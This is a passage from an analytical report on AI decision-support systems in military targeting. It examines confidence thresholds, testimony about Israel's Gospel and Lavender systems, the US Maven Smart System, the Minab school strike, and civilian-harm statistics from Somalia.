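Of these, only the category and the general order of priorities are likely to appear in a file recognisable as a record of targeting decisions. An investigator of a wrongful strike would find the nomination, the reviewer's approval and the commander's authorisation. To learn why the person was on the list, the investigator would also need the model version, the settings on that day and the history of the labels, some of which a vendor may hold. Blanchard and Bruun call the general difficulty the problem of "many hands", because a system's behaviour reflects the decisions of many people at different stages.

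They also point out that a design choice can cause harm even when nobody makes an error and the software works properly. A decision-support tool is meant to omit information, because its purpose is to reduce a confusing situation to the features that matter for targeting. Investigators who looked only for malfunctions would miss harm caused by that design.

Legal reviews might reveal these choices before a tool is in use. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun say it is less clear how far this duty covers decision-support tools than autonomous weapons. In the doctoral thesis *Combat Code Compliance*, Afina (2024) applies the law of armed conflict to the development stages of targeting AI and observes that much of the earlier attention has gone to its use.

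### Putting thresholds into orders

A more direct remedy would be for commanders to set error tolerances themselves, in writing. Armed forces already have suitable documents. Rules of engagement tell soldiers when and how they may use force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, these rules interact with targeting directives, which can restrict targets and require forces to limit collateral damage, and with tactical directives, which can restrict particular weapon systems. Military legal advisers usually write and manage the rules of engagement.

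In November 2024, Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute in The Hague led a workshop where legal, military and technical experts worked through a fictional case to see whether rules of engagement and military directives could control military AI. The institute published the results in *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025). The experts agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but thought that the complexity and unpredictability of AI may call for flexible directives written for the particular system and context. Confidence thresholds would suit such a directive because they are specific to one tool and may have to change during an operation.

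An order to nominate nobody scoring below 0.80 would be easy to follow, but its effect would change whenever the vendor retrained the model or the army moved to another district. A safer order would specify how often nominations must be correct and require staff to find the score that achieves this. That minimum should apply to the names closest to the threshold, where the evidence is weakest. A minimum for the whole list would not be enough. In the first invented territory, requiring three-quarters of the list to be correct would permit the looser threshold, where 76% of the list is correct but 45% of the added names are wrong.

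Such an order should also specify who may lower the figure and require a dated record of each change. Tests would have to continue during the operation. The Asser Institute's *'Iterative assessment'* (2025) summarises Kwik's related proposal, a framework for reducing civilian harm over successive deployments of the same system.

Rules of engagement are often secret, so the chain of command and later investigators might be able to see a threshold in them when the public can't. This secrecy has some justification, because an enemy who knew which behaviour kept people below the threshold could imitate it. A written figure could come to look like permission. A commander who has authorised an error rate of 5% may feel less troubled by people listed by mistake than one who has never seen a number. Still, she can be asked to defend the figure, and her superiors can tell her to reduce it.

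### The tolerances of human targeting

Armies made mistakes about targets long before they had this software. Any force that keeps attacking despite such mistakes accepts some rate of error, though human staffs rarely state theirs. On this view, thresholds only put a number on the error that armies already accepted, and it would be odd to object to the software because of that number.

Some evidence suggests that human analysts err even in fairly simple tasks. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which American analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven, or 30% in cloud or snow. These figures, from 2024 or earlier, don't show how often analysts or Maven mistook something else for a tank, which is the kind of error that puts civilians on a target list.

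The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* introduces a chapter in which Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock question how useful comparisons between human and AI performance are for judging whether targeting is lawful. One reason for caution is that the people and the software may be working on very different populations. A team of analysts might investigate 200 suspects, of whom 100 are fighters, and identify 80 of the fighters but wrongly name 10 of the others. The analysts would be less accurate per person than the software, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, more than six times the software's rate at its looser threshold. Yet 89% of their list would be correct, against 76% of the software's, and it would have 10 wrong names instead of 7,125, because they began with people they had some reason to suspect.

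The counter-view is right that tolerance for error existed before AI, but that is not a very convincing reason to leave current practice unchanged. The harm from analysts' unstated tolerance is limited only because they work slowly and on few cases, and software removes that limit. The comparison also gives armed forces a reason to test analysts as they would test a model, using cases with known answers from the same population.

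## What is known about Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems?

The most detailed public account of an army using this kind of software to choose targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers provided most of the detail, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their central claims.

Israel was using such software before the war. Intelligence officers who served during the 2014 operation in Gaza said the air force struck so fast that it ran out of targets of military value after three weeks. In 2019 the IDF set up a targets division, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to prepare a stock of targets in advance. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that IDF representatives called the May 2021 operation in Gaza "the first AI war". The IDF used Gospel, among other tools, in that operation.

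### Buildings, people and locations

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the targets division collects drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources, and records of individuals' and groups' movements. Gospel reportedly uses this material to identify locations to strike, including the homes of suspected militants.

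Lavender reportedly learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. According to a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, a person's rating in such a system might rise if, for example, they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant or change phones every few months. The book doesn't name Lavender, so its examples show only the kind of data involved.

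Where's Daddy tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when they enter their homes. IEMed (2025) also mentions Fire Factory, which helped to plan air strikes in 2021, and Human Rights Watch (2024) discusses a system for monitoring evacuations.

The officers' accounts put the tools together in roughly this order for a suspected junior militant in the early part of the war:

1. Lavender rates the man above the threshold that staff have set.
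2. An officer checks that the target is male, for instance by listening to his voice.
3. An officer enters his name in the tracking software.
4. The software reports that he is at home, and a targeting officer marks the house for bombing.
5. Staff compare the expected number of civilian deaths with the number currently permitted, and choose a bomb.

People act at four of these five steps. Only the second is a check on whether Lavender has picked the right man.

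### The officers' testimony

Most of this information comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, some of whom described earlier operations. One former officer said that a person looks over each Gospel target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and used AI to generate targets.

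The best-known figure in the 2023 report comes from Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff who created the targets division. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 an AI "machine" produced 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues attribute this increase to undisclosed sources, which makes the evidence for it look weaker than it is. But in December 2022 Kochavi described a much smaller increase, saying the division found as many targets in a month as the military used to find in a year. That is a twelvefold rise, whereas going from 50 a year to 100 a day is a rise of about 730 times. He may have been comparing different periods or different fronts. The figure of 50 comes from years with unusually few targets, and neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

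Official totals confirm that strikes became more frequent. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war (about 430 a day), compared with 1,500 in 11 days in 2021 (about 136 a day). By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The number of these targets that Gospel nominated is not public.

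The figures for Lavender come from the anonymous officers, four of whom said it had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak, and that the number kept changing with the score threshold and with how broadly staff defined a Hamas operative. Under the broader definitions, police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list. B. said that "we attacked at a lower threshold" on days when too few people scored high enough to be attacked.

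About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them accurate. The army then reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate of wrong names could be between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000.

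The staff's definition of a correct identification matters more. In one passage Abraham describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying an "affiliation with Hamas", and in another he takes the remaining 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. If the staff counted any affiliation as correct, more than 10% of the names could have been people outside the military wing, and lowering the threshold later would probably have raised that share.

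B. also said that each review took 20 seconds. He did dozens a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Others also said that the only check was whether the target was a man.

Two officers said the army permitted a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant, though one put it at 15 and the other at 20. According to B., the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

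| Claim | Who made it | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Kochavi, by name | Official strike totals show a faster pace |
| 37,000 people marked | Four anonymous officers | The IDF denies that it has such a kill list |
| About 10% wrong | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check | The IDF's published replies give no error rate |
| About 20 seconds a review | B., with others describing the same check | The IDF says that an analyst must examine every target independently |
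| Threshold lowered on slow days | B. | An IDF data commander said in a 2023 lecture that his unit ranks results and sets a threshold |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted | Two anonymous officers | The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually |
| Pressure to produce more targets | B. and a member of the targets division | IDF officials have publicly praised the rate of production |

The Guardian published much of the same testimony as +972, but this is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Guardian had done some of its own reporting on Gospel in 2023, using intelligence sources and little-noticed official statements, according to an extract on OODA Loop.

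A separate Washington Post investigation in December 2024 partly supports the testimony. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, senior IDF officers had debated whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened the military's intelligence work. Their debate makes the testimony harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few junior officers, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second or 10% figures.

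The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said in the part of Abraham's report archived by the AI Incident Database that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other officers said that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that the tracking software received tens of thousands of names a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing had largely ended by the time the army adopted the lists. He may have misremembered, or seen only his own unit's part of the campaign. The officers agree that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes.

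Some of the officers defended the practices they described. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another officer thought that junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time. These officers had little reason to invent flaws in practices they defended, so their testimony that the checks were brief deserves some weight. Still, six officers' accounts cannot establish what happened in every targeting unit, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

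### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF gives its fullest account in a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026. It says it is "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender autonomously select targets or that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law (IDF, 2024). According to the IDF, binding procedures require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The IDF says that the people who identify a target never make the decision to attack it.

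On this account, Gospel merges large datasets and flags certain objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst must review the basis for the suggestion and any other relevant information before proposing a target. Lavender is a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target, and the IDF says that neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate the tool is. The IDF also says that the tools make analysts' work more precise and reduce errors. In a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, it said that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

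On civilian deaths, the IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike and forbid approval by category. In its April 2024 response to the Guardian, it added that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that it "outright rejects" any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also stressed that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians, and the officers who spoke to +972 largely agreed with that point.

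Much of the IDF's reply is compatible with the officers' testimony about what happened in practice, because the reply mostly describes rules. A unit could spend 20 seconds on each name even if the army requires an independent examination. The IDF also denies that the software selects targets autonomously, but this does not address the officers' claim that people approved targets too quickly. The IDF could answer that claim with review times and the share of nominations that analysts rejected, but its published replies include neither.

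The accounts conflict on two points. First, the IDF says it forbids approval by category, but a fixed number of permitted deaths for every junior militant, with no case-by-case weighing, would be that kind of approval. Second, the IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre had described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021, and that people still made the decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, which +972's sources said the army developed for the current war. But the lecture shows that the IDF had used this kind of prediction, which the wording of its denial seems to exclude.

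Nadibaidze suggests in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that the accounts could be reconciled if the IDF intended the systems as databases for analysts, who then used them to validate targets. This fits the officers' claim that Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved its wholesale use.

The IDF has since spoken openly about its wider use of AI. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen unit, describes a campaign in Iran and Lebanon in which everyone from headquarters to the individual pilot works from the same data. Her unit's systems concern coordination, so her account adds little to the dispute over how carefully analysts in Gaza checked names.

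### How output becomes time pressure

A commander who receives ten times as many names can avoid hastier reviews by appointing more reviewers or letting the surplus wait. But according to the officers, commanders in Gaza wanted to strike as fast as the software could produce targets. Amoroso and colleagues describe the result as a bottleneck, because the software had sped up finding targets but not checking them. They add that junior staff may copy superiors who review the software's recommendations leniently, which psychologists call authority bias.

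A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that the work "really is like a factory", with no time to examine a target in depth, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues take this to mean that commanders rewarded staff for accepting the machine's suggestions. That is plausible, but the officer spoke of producing targets, which could include ones that analysts found without the software. The 20-second figure comes from a different report about a different system.

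B. said his superiors shouted for more targets because the existing ones were running out, so staff lowered the threshold on slow days. The length of the list, 37,000 names, also encouraged short checks. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At one hour per name, the work would take 4,625 shifts, or about six and a half weeks for 100 reviewers.

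Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays testimony given to the Guardian that, before the war, several officers discussed individual targets and a legal adviser had to sign off on them. That procedure suited a list of a few dozen senior commanders. Once the army had decided to target tens of thousands of junior members, it had to add reviewers, take longer or check less, and the officers say it checked less.

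### Autonomous in all but name

By the usual definition Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people enter the names, mark the houses and release the bombs. The more careful charge is that it was autonomous in all but name, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The software picks out a person by scoring him above the threshold.
2. A strike on him goes ahead unless somebody objects.
3. The reviewer's check cannot detect the errors that the software typically makes.
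4. No later step detects them either.
5. So the approval adds no decision about whether this person is a target, and those listed by mistake are no safer than they would be without a reviewer.

The testimony quite strongly supports the claim about the reviewer's check. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Other known errors included relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Checking the target's sex catches a phone that a militant has passed to his wife, but it misses any of these mistakes in which the person is a man. For example, if 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and 15 of those 100 are women, the check removes the 15 and leaves 85 wrong names out of 985, which lowers the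 error rate only from 10% to 8.6%.

It is less clear whether later steps would catch the mistakes. If the tracking software follows the phone that misled Lavender, as B.'s example suggests, it will lead the aircraft to the wrong man's home. The estimate of civilian deaths covers the other people in the house and does not check the target's identity. But a commander had to authorise the strike, and the IDF says that commanders receive intelligence about each target. The officers said little about how often a commander questioned a man's identity.

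The conclusion holds only if reviewers lacked either the time or the information to check the intelligence behind the rating, and nobody else checked it for them. According to the sources, both conditions were met for junior men on Lavender's list during part of the war's early phase. The sources don't claim this about senior commanders, on whom officers spent more time. For Gospel, they describe hurried checks but not the system's typical errors, so their accounts don't show whether the checks would have caught those errors. The IDF denies that an analyst could lawfully have skipped the independent examination. Its records could largely settle this if they show how long reviewers spent on each name, whether they opened the underlying intelligence and how many names they rejected.

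A defender of the practice could accept the facts and still argue that people made the decision, because staff tested a sample, learned that about one name in ten was wrong, and chose to proceed. One officer said, "Mistakes were treated statistically." This resembles setting rules in advance, which Wood regards as a form of control over a weapon, and it is a good reason to hold the people who approved the practice responsible for its predictable errors. But they made a decision about a whole class of people, and nobody had considered whether a particular man with a borrowed phone was a militant. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon within chosen limits makes the same kind of decision, so the defence largely concedes that the practice is comparable to using such a weapon.

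The argument therefore holds only for the identification of junior targets, to which human approval added almost nothing if the officers are right. People still decided when to strike, which bomb to use and how much harm to bystanders to accept, and each of them could have refused.

### The software and the commanders' policies

Some critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", a label quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The label focuses on the software, but many of the practices the officers described were policies that an army could adopt with a handwritten list.

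Commanders widened the target category to all of Hamas's military wing. They also decided to attack men at home, usually at night with their families present, and to use unguided bombs on junior militants because precise ones were expensive. They set the number of civilian deaths that staff could accept. Other policies had little to do with identifying militants. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war were "power targets", the military's term for high-rises and public buildings. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on accounts from 15 Israeli officers, reports that the army bombed residential areas when it did not know exactly where Hamas commanders were hiding beneath them.

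A simple calculation shows how much the limit on civilian deaths per strike could matter. If 100 strikes on homes each killed 15 bystanders, and ten of the targets were wrongly identified, 1,510 civilians would die, including the ten men listed by mistake. A perfect reviewer would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 160 people, about 11% of the total. Lowering the limit from 15 deaths to five, with no better review, would save 1,000, or 66%. Real strikes didn't always kill as many people as the limit allowed, but under such a policy most civilian deaths come from strikes on correctly identified militants.

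Overall casualty figures are weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy. In 2025, Abraham reported that a classified Israeli database recorded some 8,900 militants killed by May of that year, which implied that at least 83% of the Palestinian dead were civilians. If that proportion is right, it is strong evidence about the conduct of the war as a whole, but it cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate because it covers every kind of attack and includes bystanders killed beside genuine militants.

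The software made it practical to extend these policies to junior operatives. Israel attacked family homes in 2014 without Lavender, and those attacks accounted for 606 deaths, about a quarter of the civilians killed in that operation. But the officers said that in earlier wars analysts could investigate only a few dozen senior targets individually, and B. said that before October 2023 the army "didn't know who the junior operatives were". The army could have done little with an order to attack all of them without a way to identify them and find their homes. Lavender and Where's Daddy did both, but they also produced errors that the 20-second check missed.

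## What is known about the US Maven Smart System?

American officers, contractors and researchers have described the Maven Smart System openly, so the public account of it depends less on anonymous insiders than the account of Lavender does. Most of what they have published is about speed, and very little of it shows how often the system or its users are wrong.

### From drone video to every command

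The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to bring AI into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence more closely with operations, which in practice meant linking the people who find targets with the units that fire at them. The army first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project, but Cukor found a more willing partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force whose artillery officers needed targets.

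Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Since then the name "Maven" has referred to two things, which *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) distinguishes: the image-recognition models that several contractors trained on drone and satellite pictures, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that combines the data feeds on one display. A site can therefore appear on a Maven screen even if no image model has recognised it, for instance because an old intelligence record lists it.

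The US military deployed the models to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American staff used Maven to look for Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described a case in which the Americans reported what they took to be a mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" rather than targets because they did not want to count as direct participants in the war.

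By March 2026, Maven had more than 25,000 accounts across every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field). That month, the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record, which would give it steady funding from Congress. Manson expected the change by the end of September.

### From detection to an assigned weapon

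The table shows how a target moves through the system. Every row except the one on weapons comes from Probasco's description of the version that the XVIII Airborne Corps used in 2023 and early 2024. The weapons row comes from Manson's account of the war with Iran.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combines satellite images and other sensor feeds | Selects which algorithms to run |
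| Detect | Highlights images that may show a target | An intelligence analyst reviews them |
| Choose | Carries the request up the chain of command | Decision-makers choose and approve targets |
| Match a weapon | Pairs the target with a weapon considered suitable | Not described in detail |
| Strike | Passes the approved request to a firing unit | The unit fires |
| Assess | Stores the damage reports | Analysts examine the damage |

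People formally act at nearly every step. But only the analyst's review is clearly a check on whether the software has recognised the object correctly, and the analyst mostly sees what the software has highlighted. Soldiers in the exercises also filter the candidates down to lawful targets, but Probasco doesn't say how long this takes or what information they see.

Much of the time saved seems to come from speeding up routine office work. Before Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data. They requested permission, matched munitions and passed on approvals by hand, which left many opportunities for error. Software that moves files faster and copies coordinates correctly can reduce mistakes without taking judgement away from anyone. The concern is with the first two steps, where the software also affects what the analyst looks at.

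### Scarlet Dragon and the 20-for-2,000 claim

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed this workflow in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. Each exercise starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Software developers attend, and changes follow in 90-day cycles. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and the developers adjusted it. This is a strength of the programme, since many armed forces would have had to wait for a new contract to make such a change.

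General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones. Efficiency is easier to observe in an exercise than the rate of wrong nominations, and it became the programme's main claim to success. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people had to look at every target in turn.

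The figure of 20 comes from the comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which about 20 people with Maven did the work of more than 2,000. Probasco's wording is narrower than most retellings. She writes that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match" the performance of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. There are several reasons to treat the ratio as a rough impression:

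- **Setting.** The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who moved and hid. The corps seems to have shown its ability mainly in exercises.
- **Headcount.** The 20 are the members of the cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, a phrase that may take in people who supported it from elsewhere. The 20 also had help, including from at least 21 companies that worked on the software.
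- **Output.** Probasco doesn't define performance or give a number of targets, correct or otherwise.
- **Source.** Her team interviewed people involved in the programme and watched one exercise. She does not cite a controlled trial.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a different comparison with the same war. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in 2003 had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That would be a 1,300- to 2,600-fold gain in efficiency per target, compared with the 100-fold gain implied by the corps's figures. The estimates may differ because planning fixed targets before the 2003 invasion and chasing moving ones during it were different jobs. Either way, the baseline is too imprecise to support a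 precise ratio. Sankar also has a commercial interest in the comparison because Palantir sells the product.

By his figures, a person who worked 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had five minutes for each of the 2,000 targets. That might be enough time to assign a weapon to a target that others have already verified, but hardly enough to verify one.

### How well the models recognise objects

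Public accuracy figures are few and old. The clearest comparison of analysts and Maven is still the Bloomberg one, in which analysts recognised tanks 84% of the time and Maven 60%. Manson's book adds some figures for the first generation of models. These models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%, according to *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars.

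"Detection accuracy" can mean several things. If it means the share of real objects that the model finds, a model with 30% accuracy misses 70 of every 100 vehicles, and analysts who look only at highlighted images will miss them too. Like the tank figures, this share would not measure how often the model raises a false alarm.

A model can also score better because someone has made its task easier. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the suppliers, at one point found the finer categories too hard and reduced them to people and vehicles. The object might be only three pixels wide. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not. A model that reliably labels a shopper "person" is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish a civilian from a fighter.

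Manson stresses that this early case does not represent today's algorithms, which improved markedly during US support for Ukraine. That is plausible, since image recognition in general has advanced so much. But comparable figures for the versions in use in 2026 do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is or whether it holds in new terrain.

### Strike rates in the war with Iran

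The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces said they struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 31 March, the 32nd day, the administration put the total at 11,000, or about 340 a day. This is somewhat fewer than the 430 a day the IDF reported for the first 35 days in Gaza, though the two armed forces may count targets differently.

It is much harder to say how many of these targets AI found. Each of the three claims in circulation is weaker than it first appears.

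Anthropic's language model Claude, which works inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A similar number of targets were struck, but nobody has published the two lists, so it is unclear whether they were the same targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

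A second claim, made in Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), is that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The commentary links to an article from 20 March, when the total must have been well below 13,500, since the official count was 11,000 eleven days later. Even if the claim is true, it may not mean much. Manson describes Maven as a common operating platform, a shared map that staff throughout the military use, so it could "support" a strike on an airfield that analysts had listed decades earlier.

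The third concerns capacity. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. The later figure is nearly 15 times the average number of targets struck each day in Iran, so capacity alone cannot have set the pace of the campaign. Commanders either turned down most candidates or never ran the system at its limit.

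Manson says that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI". Admiral Cooper said that AI sped up the work but that people made the final decisions. AI probably made a campaign of this speed easier to run, but it is unknown how many strikes would not have happened without it.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children were killed.

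The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The sequence of failures, as officials described it to American newspapers, began long before the war:

1. The main American target database listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.
2. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
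3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database.
4. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.
5. In February 2026 the administration ordered a very large opening attack, which shortened the time for settling on targets. Officials used satellite imagery that was reportedly seven years old and did not show the school.
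6. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the compound.

The fifth step is puzzling because seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, when the football pitch was already visible in satellite images. Either the imagery was older or of lower quality than reported, or someone looked at it and did not recognise a school.

The error in the record was human and predated Maven's use as a targeting system. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Everyone who works later in the targeting process relies on these entries, much as they rely on the target categories and labels that staff choose before a model runs. A reviewer who saw the site marked as a Revolutionary Guard facility, with matching coordinates, would have had good reason to approve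 it.

Pentagon investigators nevertheless listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with faulty intelligence and old satellite pictures, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed the rushed timetable and cuts to the teams that work on protecting civilians. The headline of NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* goes further than these findings. Despite its own headline, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. No one has shown that an image model mistook the school for a barracks, or that Claude suggested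 it as a target.

Over-reliance could mean at least two things here. Staff may have misunderstood the system and assumed that whatever appeared in Maven was already verified. Or commanders may have used its speed to approve more targets than anyone could verify, knowing that some records were out of date. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these the investigators meant. Training might help with the first problem, but the second calls for fewer targets or more staff.

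Analysts could have checked the targets despite the speed of the campaign. If comparing one fixed site with a recent image takes half an hour, 63 analysts could check a thousand sites in one eight-hour shift. US doctrine includes an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

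Software might have prevented the strike by comparing the target list with public maps. Some targeting experts want this comparison to be automatic, so that a person would look again at any site that a map marks as a school. The check would use AI to slow down a few decisions, although Maven's developers have mostly used it to make all targeting decisions faster.

The full findings have not been published. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, yet more than 120 days later the administration had neither accepted blame nor released a report. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report was nearly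 complete and that the defence secretary's advisers meant to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Until the report is published, the finding about AI rests on anonymous officials' accounts of it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, but in November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried to examine a longer record by comparing American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's models arrived there in December 2017. Airwars compiles its figures from many sources, mostly local Somali news and social media, and counts the minimum number of civilian deaths that those sources support. The totals below come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

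| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. Had deaths per strike stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the greater number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also small enough, given the sample sizes, that it could be due to chance.

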